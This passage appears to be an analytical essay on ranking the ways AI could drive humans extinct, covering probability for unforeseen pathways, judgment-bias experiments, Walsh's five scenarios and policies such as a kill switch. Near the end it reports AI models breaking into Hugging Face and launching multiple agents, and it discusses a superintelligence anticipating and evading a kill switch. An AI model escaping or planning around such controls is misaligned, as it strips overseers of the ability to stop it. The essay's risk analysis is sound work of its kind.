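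The reader was right to ask where the 1% came from. But spreading the probability evenly over all decades treats the 2030s as no more likely than the 1830s, even though people now have computers, models that outdo expert reviewers in some fields, and an enormous industry trying to build advanced AI. A failed search for a pathway doesn't settle what the starting probability should be, so anyone who uses this argument has to defend that probability separately.

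### Treating uncertainty as safety

Someone who knows that nobody can foresee the outcome may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander summarizes this mistake as the argument that the situation is completely uncertain and therefore everything will be fine.

He wrote it in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody at the start foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. Cowen saw extinction as a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and advised people to "take the plunge".

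The danger from AI doesn't fall when somebody lists more harmless outcomes, or rise when somebody lists more ways for it to kill people. Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion, colonize Venus or kill everyone. If we listed a hundred such possibilities and treated them as equally likely, the chance that they kill everyone would come out at 1%, and inventing another hundred harmless ones would halve it.

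He finds the same mistake in the early days of the coronavirus pandemic. Officials said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, but nobody had yet done the studies that could have found any. In the calculation, d was close to zero, and officials treated it as close to one.

Part of Cowen's argument still holds. He points out that it is easier to describe how things could be destroyed than how a complicated society would hold together, so people who spend a long time imagining the future tend to become more pessimistic. That is a good reason not to judge a catastrophe likely just because its description is vivid. It is also a reason to distrust any search for pathways that doesn't look equally hard for ways people could notice the danger and stop it. But it doesn't justify a low probability by itself, because people may also have failed to imagine the dangers.

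### Timothy Gowers reconsiders

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described discovering how little he had searched for a pathway. He used to think that climate change deserved his anxiety more than AI did. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who wrote a taxonomy with Critch that sorts extinction scenarios by intent, won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Tsimerman announced that he was leaving the subject to work on AI safety, and invited Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, as he explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026).

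Gowers thinks of the debate in layers. The first layer is the objections people think of when they first hear the claim. Next come the standard replies, then the replies to those. It had disheartened him that people who deny climate change repeated first-layer objections whose answers anyone could find in seconds. He now realized that his own objections to extinction risk were of the same kind.

His main objection had been that an AI can't want to kill everyone unless it has wants, and he doubted that it had any. He put arguments at this level to Yudkowsky in a three-hour conversation recorded in January 2025, which was never released. He suspects this was partly because the arguments didn't interest Yudkowsky.

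Gowers admits that he had been avoiding the subject. He was afraid that if he came to believe in, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would have to do something about it or be unable to look his young grandson in the face. He had put off reading the book by Yudkowsky and Soares for the same reason. When another mathematician gave him a copy, he finished it within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected.

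Gowers's experience is better evidence about how people search for arguments than about how dangerous AI is. A very able person can sincerely report seeing no serious argument for concern when he has not looked for one, and that report should then carry little weight. But his change of attitude is not strong evidence that AI will kill everyone, because a reply can exist without being correct, and there may be further layers of argument above it. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He asks only that people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons learn the replies to those reasons, and then find their own answers to the replies.

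## Leaving probability for unlisted pathways

A ranking needs a figure for the catch-all for unlisted pathways, and that figure affects the named pathways too. If someone starts from an overall extinction risk of, say, 10%, the catch-all's share comes out of that 10% and leaves less for the named pathways. If they instead add up the named pathways to get the overall risk, leaving out the catch-all makes the total too low. For example, if the named pathways add up to 7% but make up only 70% of the overall risk, the overall risk is 7% ÷ 0.7, or 10%.

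Experiments suggest that people usually make this kind of entry too small, and that expertise only partly corrects the mistake.

### Fault trees with missing branches

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known of these experiments in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "All Other Problems". The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and divide them among the branches.

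Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers told everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Students with a shortened tree should therefore have put the missing faults under "All Other Problems". The researchers later repeated the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

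| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first group, "other" should have grown by 39 percentage points but grew by only six. Most of the missing probability went to the branches the students could still see. For instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although the students had learned nothing new about batteries.

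Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the probability they should have to "other", compared with 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough.

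In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If the same thing happens with AI, a short list of pathways could lower people's estimates of the total risk as well as distort each pathway's share of it.

These experiments can't tell us how much probability to add to a catch-all for extinction. The "correct" figures came from other participants' answers to the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. Students could also reasonably assume that a professional-looking diagram included the most important causes. Most importantly, the researchers knew which branches they had removed, whereas nobody knows how much is missing from a list of extinction pathways, and the right correction depends on that amount.

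### Describing a possibility in parts

In their original paper, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general account of how people judge probabilities around this kind of effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description usually gets a higher probability. For example, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

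*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found the same effect among doctors. The study gave 59 hospital doctors a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The others had a longer list, with three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list, but received a total of 69% on average. The average estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

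The effect also appeared when the doctors could hardly have forgotten the alternatives. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors about a heart attack patient. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The four average estimates added up to 164%. With only two outcomes, survival or death in hospital, the estimates from two groups of medical students added up to 99%. People therefore gave too much weight to the possibility described in detail, compared with alternatives grouped together, and were not just exaggerating whatever the researchers asked about.

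A catch-all for unlisted pathways is especially vulnerable to this effect because nobody can describe its contents in parts. The 164% also suggests that if people judge each named pathway separately, their estimates may add up to more than 100%. Adding a generous catch-all would raise the total further, so the named shares have to shrink to make room for it.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For AI, that could mean first dividing the probability between listed and unlisted methods, then dividing the listed share among disease, war and the other methods on the list. Someone who starts with a vivid story about drones hunting survivors, and asks at the end what else might happen, will probably leave too little probability for unlisted methods.

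### Counting what has turned up only once

Statisticians have a method for estimating how often something new will appear. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If someone has made N observations, and N₁ of the types observed have appeared exactly once, then

probability that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁ ÷ N.

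Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 200 birds from 15 species, and has seen six of those species only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. This is because any of the 200 birds could equally well have arrived last, and the last bird would have been a new species only if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of six of the 200.

The Good-Turing estimate could be useful for ordinary AI accidents. If a company sorted 500 accidents by cause and 20 causes appeared only once, it could expect about 4% of future accidents to have a cause it had not seen before. But the result would depend on how finely the company sorted the accidents, because treating each software bug as its own cause would produce far more one-off causes than grouping them all under "software bugs".

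There are no past cases of human extinction, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Using smaller disasters instead would require assuming that extinction would come from the same process. That assumption is reasonable for bird sightings, but less so for an adversary, which can choose a method because nobody expects it.

Suppose a bank has recorded 1,000 attempted robberies, five of them by methods that appeared only once. The Good-Turing formula gives a 0.5% chance that the next robber will use a new method. A robber who has studied the bank's defenses has a strong reason to try one, so the true chance could be much higher. But a robber who finds the vault open has no reason to invent a method. Similarly, a superintelligence facing strong defenses might look for a method that people had missed, while one that already controlled a robot economy might not need a new method at all. The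 Good-Turing estimate could therefore be too low or too high.

### Ord's entry for unforeseen risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave unforeseen risks of human origin their own estimate, a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. That is a third of his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI, but more than 30 times his estimate for either nuclear war or climate change. MichaelA discusses these figures in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

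Ord also put "other" human-made risks at 1 in 50. These are dangers he could name, including nanotechnology, contact with aliens and microbes brought back from other planets. He listed unforeseen risks separately, whereas the 2021 researcher survey combined the two in its "other" category.

Ord's total for all risks was about 1 in 6, and unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of that. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the other estimates stayed the same, the unforeseen share could be anywhere from about 8% to over 40%. MichaelA thought even a factor of three was surprisingly precise for this subject, and that estimates of this kind might be off by more than a factor of ten.

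The one-fifth share can't be applied to a ranking of AI pathways. Ord's figures cover existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. AI also has its own entry in his list, so a superintelligence that killed everyone by an unknown method would presumably count under AI, not under "unforeseen". His "unforeseen" entry is mainly useful as an example of good practice, because he stated a number for what he couldn't foresee and readers who disagree can replace it.

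### Allowing for a flawed analysis

Even a pathway that researchers have examined can turn out to be more dangerous than they concluded, because their analysis may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report can only give the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

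P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an analysis like RAND's put the risk of extinction by nuclear war at 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the analysis has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the risk would be 10% if it were. The total is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005095,

or about 0.005. That is 50 times the figure in the analysis, and about 98% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Other assumptions give very different answers:

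| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.0% |

A 5% chance of a serious mistake isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular situation and its calculations. If these have a 99%, 97% and 99% chance of being good enough, respectively, the whole argument has about a 95% chance of holding up (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99).

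All three parts have failed in practice. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. The designers of an American nuclear bomb tested in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving one of the bomb's ingredients, so they expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15. As for calculations, about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

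The risk if the analysis is wrong is much harder to estimate, because a flawed argument for safety doesn't mean the danger is real. Ord and colleagues give the example of a particle collider in the United States. A safety analysis put the chance of it destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a serious gap in the argument. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. But when they corrected for this, they got an even lower limit, less than one in a trillion.

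Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake in a tiny estimate is unlikely to have made it too high, because almost any other number would be larger. They add that the reverse applies to very high estimates. Suppose an argument puts the probability of extinction at 99% but has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10% if it is wrong. The overall probability is then 81%. Estimates in the middle change much less, so the formula matters most for people who are nearly certain that extinction will or won't happen.

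Anyone who uses both this formula and a catch-all has to avoid counting the same mistake twice. If researchers have underestimated how many people a nuclear winter would kill, the extra risk belongs under nuclear war. The catch-all is for the risk from pathways they missed entirely.

### When a new possibility appears

Bayes' rule works only for possibilities someone has already thought of, because a new one has no earlier probability to revise. Economists and philosophers call this situation unawareness.

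In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed that people who become aware of a new possibility keep the relative likelihoods of the old ones the same. Suppose someone divides all imagined extinctions among disease (50%), war (30%) and warming (20%), and then learns of a new pathway that seems to deserve 10%. The old shares shrink to 45%, 27% and 18%, still in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. This rule keeps people from changing the old ratios for no reason, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new pathway should get.

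That person had left no probability for unlisted pathways. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't currently imagine and have beliefs about how likely that is. With a 20% catch-all for everything else, the original shares would have been 40% for disease, 24% for war and 16% for warming. The new pathway's 10% could then come from the catch-all, leaving the other shares unchanged.

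The catch-all would then fall to 10%, but perhaps it shouldn't stay there. Finding a pathway that everyone had missed is also a sign that the list was less complete than people thought. Under the Good-Turing estimate, if the birdwatcher's next bird is a new species, the chance that the one after it will also be new rises from 3% (6 ÷ 200) to about 3.5% (7 ÷ 201). So it makes sense to move at least some of the lost probability back to the catch-all from the named pathways.

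Some philosophers reject the rule of keeping the old ratios because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose engineers thought of a machine that could find isolated survivors anywhere on Earth. Such a machine would remove the main obstacle to extinction by disease but make little difference to extinction by extreme warming, so the ratio between their probabilities should change.

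In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) find it puzzling that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them, since people can't control which possibilities they are unaware of and each discovery takes them by surprise. An experienced traveler can expect more surprises in an unfamiliar country than at home without being able to say what they will be. Similarly, people have much more experience of terrorists than of superintelligences, which is another reason to give a superintelligence the larger catch-all.

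### Choosing a figure

Any particular number may still be arbitrary. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* presents a forceful version of this objection, which is that the possibilities people know about barely constrain how they should model the ones they don't. On this view, people should assign a very wide range of probabilities, possibly too wide to support a decision.

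*Unawareness as a computational constraint* compares someone who hasn't thought of a possibility to someone who hasn't finished a long calculation. Before finishing, she can still estimate the answer and revise her estimate as she works. This is a good defense of assigning a probability to unlisted pathways, but it gives little help in deciding what that probability should be.

Leaving out the catch-all is still a choice, because it gives unlisted pathways a share of exactly zero. Zero is among the hardest figures to defend, since it means that people have already thought of every way a superintelligence could kill everyone. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the *Challenger* space shuttle, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. There were no large statistical trials to rely on, so NASA had to use rough expert judgments to decide whether to launch.

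If unknown dangers always deserve some probability, a person could misuse a catch-all to argue against doing anything at all. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that even dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, and answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. Unknown methods of killing people don't cancel out if an AI is looking for one that works. But people would be looking for ways to stop it, and some of those are unforeseen too, so an estimate of the total risk should allow for both.

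One way to make the figure less arbitrary is to divide it according to who chooses the method. Suppose humans choose it in 25% of the imagined extinctions and AI in the other 75%. Humans would mostly use weapons they already know about, so 5% might be enough for unlisted methods in their part. For AI, 20% would be reasonable if broad headings such as "engineered disease" already cover most of what it might do, or if it could finish the job with ordinary robots. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would usually find something better might say 60%. The catch-all would then be between

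0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.20 ≈ 16%

and

0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60 ≈ 46%.

These inputs are judgments, not measurements, but people can argue about each of them separately.

A ranking may not need a more precise estimate. Suppose the largest named pathway accounts for 40% of the extinctions that named pathways cause. If the catch-all has a share u of all extinctions, the largest named pathway has 0.4 × (1 − u), and the catch-all ranks first whenever u is more than about 29%. People who put u at 35% or 45% would therefore both rank the catch-all first, while those who put it at 16% would not. The named pathways keep the same order whatever u is, as long as the catch-all reduces each one's share by the same proportion.

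## Putting the ranking together and checking it

Toby Walsh thinks a method nobody can foresee is the least likely way for AI to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to use such a method. Their view differs from his partly because they have different AI systems in mind, and partly because of how he built his list.

### Walsh's five scenarios

In his September 2026 article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, Walsh orders his scenarios "roughly from most vague to most precise" and argues that the same order runs from least to most probable:

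1. AI uses a method that people can't know in advance.
2. A superintelligence turns everything into paperclips.
3. AI designs and releases an engineered disease.
4. AI sets off a nuclear war.
5. AI causes society to break down, for example through misinformation.

Walsh's main reassurance about the unknowable method is that superintelligence may still be some distance away. He writes that current models are very good at particular problems, but that this is different from outdoing people in every domain. He admits that AI had just solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics and seemed to be closing in on others.

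If superintelligence is far off, more of the near-term risk comes from less capable systems. But that lowers the near-term risk from the paperclip scenario and the unknowable one equally, and it gives no reason to think a superintelligence would use only methods people know about. Walsh also objects that courts and protesters would get in the way of the paperclip scenario, but they might not stop an AI that had already taken control.

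Walsh takes engineered disease more seriously. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarizes his evidence, starting with a Stanford University experiment. Researchers used an AI model of genetic sequences to design 16 new viruses, and a mail-order laboratory made them for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. He also offers some reassurance, noting that COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity and that the Black Death would probably do far less damage today because of modern medicine and sanitation. Those comparisons are useful for judging natural outbreaks, but less useful for judging an attacker who picks a disease that medicine can't handle. The Stanford experiment shows that designing a virus has become fairly cheap, but not that anyone could design one that reaches every human.

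Walsh points to several occasions when human or technical error nearly started a nuclear war. Nuclear networks are supposed to be cut off from the internet, but in 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian facility on a USB drive and disabled centrifuges there. AI could also give armed forces false intelligence and push them into a catastrophic decision. These are good reasons to think AI could start a nuclear war, but they have no bearing on whether anyone would survive it.

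### Motives, means and survivors

The paperclip scenario describes an AI's motive and engineered disease is a means, so one extinction could involve both. Walsh's claim that disease is more probable than paperclips therefore doesn't compare two alternatives. The paperclip scenario does include one distinct means of extinction, in which machines take over the land and materials that people need. A list of means should call that displacement and leave the AI's motives to a separate list.

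Social breakdown has a different problem, which is that it might not kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it. Misinformation is unlikely to meet these conditions, because subsistence farmers without internet access would hardly encounter it.

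Martin's "decay" category is more suitable, as it covers structural failures that make extinction significantly more likely without a single destructive war or a dramatic takeover. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer believe anything officials say would cope badly with a pandemic. This loss of trust would then contribute to extinction by disease, and counting it as a separate pathway would count the same deaths twice.

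Walsh's order is easier to defend as a ranking of how likely each disaster is to begin. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of causing a serious social breakdown, and one such breakdown in 10,000 leads to extinction. The probability of extinction by that route is 0.30 × 0.0001, or 0.003%. Now suppose a hostile superintelligence has a 1% chance of appearing but kills everyone in one case out of five. That gives 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%, which is almost 70 times as high.

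Walsh has some support for putting nuclear war above disease. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered disease to reduce humanity below 5,000 people. But they were considering wars and diseases from any cause. The RAND team looked specifically at what an AI could do and was more worried about disease, so the order of these two is still open.

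### Whether vague means improbable

Walsh's ranking goes wrong most seriously where it treats vagueness as a sign of improbability. If A and B are two claims, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

and since P(B | A) can't be more than 1, the two claims together can't be more probable than A alone. Adding detail to a story can therefore never make it more probable. It usually makes it less so, as in this invented example:

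| Claim | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | | 10% |
| AI kills everyone with an engineered disease | 10% × 0.3 | 3% |
| It does so after building a robot economy | 3% × 0.5 | 1.5% |
| And it does so before 2035 | 1.5% × 0.4 | 0.6% |

The last version is the most vivid, and many people would find it the most convincing. Tversky and Koehler found that people tend to give a more detailed description of an event a higher probability.

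However, the rule doesn't prove that unlisted pathways belong at the top. "AI kills everyone by some method or other" is vague because it includes every method, so it must be at least as probable as any one of them. "AI kills everyone by a method on nobody's list" is also vague, but it excludes disease, war and everything else already described. If the total risk is 10%, the probability of an unlisted method could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Walsh may be right to rank it below disease, but he needs a better reason than its vagueness.

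One such reason is that we know disease can kill on a huge scale, whereas nobody knows whether a workable unlisted method exists. Evidence like this often comes with detail, which may be why evidence and detail are easy to confuse. When the RAND team calculated that certain manufactured gases could make the planet unlivable, extinction by deliberate warming became more probable because the team had learned something about the atmosphere. If a novelist then added which company makes the gases and who runs it, the story would be more detailed but less likely to come true.

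Yudkowsky and Soares apply the rule correctly by presenting their story about an AI called Sable as just one illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz picked out three doubtful steps in it. If each had a 70% chance, given the ones before, all three would happen only about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). A reader who rejects the story for that reason has rejected only one of many possible versions of events. Some of the others involve ordinary diseases and drones, so even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would defeat humanity somehow, it wouldn't necessarily use a method nobody has named.

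### How long AI stays at a human level

Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence. They also set out their view separately from the book, in a paper with several colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". That claim doesn't cover a terrorist group that gets help from a chatbot.

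Bensinger and colleagues also argue that AI tends to pass through the human range of ability quickly, which is a reason to think that most of the danger comes from superintelligence. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best. If AI's ability to plan and do research grew that fast, there would be little time in which an AI was dangerous but still limited to methods people had thought of.

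But Go is a favorable example. Its rules never change, and a program can play millions of games against itself, but nobody can speed up laboratory experiments or factory construction to the same extent. AI could be superhuman at mathematics for years while still being mediocre at running a supply chain. During those years, people who misuse it could be the greater danger, and they would mostly choose weapons they had heard of.

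Walsh could therefore be right about the less capable systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence. Combining these views in one ranking requires estimating how much of the risk comes from each kind of AI.

### A worked example

The shares in this example are invented. They cover four pathways:

- **Unlisted:** a method that nobody has described.
- **Displacement:** people die because a machine economy takes or ruins what they need to live, without anyone attacking them.
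- **Disease:** an engineered disease kills people, and something may hunt down the survivors.
- **Nuclear war:** a war kills everyone directly or through famine.

Without the condition about attacks, displacement would overlap with the other pathways. If an AI clears people off the land with a disease, the extinction counts under disease rather than displacement.

Suppose that a superintelligence would use an unlisted method in 60% of the extinctions it caused, and that less capable AI, or people using it, would do so in only 10%. The other shares are in the first two columns of figures below. To combine them, let s be the fraction of the total extinction risk that comes from superintelligence. Each pathway's overall share is then

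s × (share if superintelligent) + (1 − s) × (share if less capable).

With s at 80%, unlisted pathways get 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%.

| Pathway | If superintelligent | If less capable | Overall, s = 80% | Overall, s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | 60% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Displacement | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Disease | 15% | 50% | 22% | 43% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 20% | 8% | 17% |

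Unlisted pathways rank first by a wide margin when most of the risk comes from superintelligence, and disease ranks first when most of it comes from elsewhere. The two swap places when s, superintelligence's share of the risk, is about 47%. Two people who agree on every figure in the first two columns could therefore rank them in opposite orders if they disagree about s.

The quantity s is the share of total extinction risk that comes from superintelligence, not the probability that anyone builds one. Suppose that probability is only 20%, and that the risk of extinction is 25% with a superintelligence and 0.5% without one. Superintelligence then contributes 0.20 × 25%, or 5 percentage points of risk, and the world without it contributes 0.80 × 0.5%, or 0.4 points. So s is 5 ÷ 5.4, or about 93%, even though superintelligence probably never arrives. For disease to lead the ranking at the same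 20%, a superintelligence would have to be less than about three and a half times as dangerous as a world without one. Walsh's point that superintelligence may be far off is therefore not enough by itself to put disease ahead of unlisted pathways.

The order also depends heavily on the 60%, which is the least certain number in the table. If it were 30%, with the difference shared proportionally among the other three pathways and s at 80%, displacement would lead with 32%, followed by disease with 31% and unlisted pathways with 26%. Those three are too close together to rank with confidence.

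A pathway's rank doesn't show how worried someone is about it, either. Someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 20% and s at 80% ranks disease second, with a probability of 0.20 × 22%, or 4.4%. Someone who puts the total at 1% and s at 20% ranks disease first, but with a probability of only 0.01 × 43%, or 0.43%. The first person ranks disease lower but thinks it about ten times as likely to kill everyone.

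### What each ranking means for action

People can defend against disease and nuclear war separately. Companies that make genetic material can check who is ordering what, and governments can keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions. The online essay *On thinking about AI risks concretely* criticizes the usual arguments about AI for not saying how AIs would kill people. It largely agrees with a critic who says such arguments show that a catastrophe is conceivable but give no guidance on what to do. If disease accounts for 43% of the risk, this criticism is serious, because talk of unimaginable methods would distract from work that people could start now.

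Nobody can build a specific defense against an unlisted method, so the only options are to make the AI less likely to try to harm anyone, keep it under control or not build it. Displacement is on the list, but it calls for much the same response, since storing food won't help for long once machines own the farmland. Shelters in remote places are a partial exception, because they would help against many kinds of disaster, possibly including some nobody has thought of, but they would help much less against an AI that was looking for them.

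Blocking one method also saves fewer lives than its share suggests, because an attacker may switch to another. Suppose people found a perfect defense against engineered disease. A superintelligence that would have used disease might find another way to kill everyone 90% of the time, while a less capable attacker might manage it half the time. With s at 80%, disease accounts for 22 points out of every 100 points of extinction risk, 12 from superintelligence and 10 from less capable AI. The defense would remove only 12 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5, or about 6 of those 22 points. The same calculation for the other value of s, and for a policy that halved the risk from superintelligence, gives:

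| Action | Risk removed, s = 80% | Risk removed, s = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect defense against engineered disease | 6 points | 20 points |
| Halving the risk from superintelligence | 40 points | 10 points |

The table leaves out what each action would cost, whether anyone could carry it out, and the other benefits of defenses against disease. These defenses could save millions of people from pandemics that would not cause extinction, which is a good reason to work on them even for someone who puts unlisted pathways first.

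Politicians have started to propose measures that act on AI itself. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes the Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House. The bill would require the biggest AI companies to set up a way to quickly disable systems that act recklessly. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced legislation to pause the development of AI data centers, and has called on President Trump to agree with China's president, Xi Jinping, on a ban on superintelligence. Trump has called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax", and the White House and Silicon Valley investors oppose restrictions.

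A kill switch can work against any method the AI uses, as long as people notice in time and the switch reaches every copy. The breakouts in the summer of 2026 give reason to doubt both conditions. Klare reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had launched multiple AI agents, and a switch would have to stop all of them. A switch could still work well against systems that people can watch and outthink, but it is weaker protection against a superintelligence, which could expect the switch and plan around it. A ban on superintelligence would avoid that problem, but it would have to hold in every country capable of building one, and people would lose whatever benefits superintelligence might have brought.

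Bensinger and colleagues argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe, which fits their view that superintelligence itself is the danger. Critch and Tsimerman, whose categories include killings by states, companies and individuals, hope that describing the possibilities in public will build support for preventive measures. Their approach makes more sense the lower s is. A treaty that stopped superintelligence completely would still leave a fifth of the risk if s were 80%, and four-fifths if s were 20%.

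### Questions to ask of any ranking

A reader can check a published ranking of extinction pathways by asking:

- Does every entry end with nobody alive, including people in remote places?
- Could one extinction fit two entries, and if so, which one does it count under?
- Has the author mixed motives, such as making paperclips, with means, such as disease?
- Is there an entry for unlisted pathways, and does it have a number?
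- Does the order reflect how likely each disaster is to start, or how likely it is to start and then kill everyone?
- What kind of AI does the ranking assume, and how much of the risk comes from that kind?
- Did an entry rise because of evidence, or because somebody told a more detailed story about it?
- Would the order change if someone split an entry in two, or altered the least certain figure by a plausible amount?
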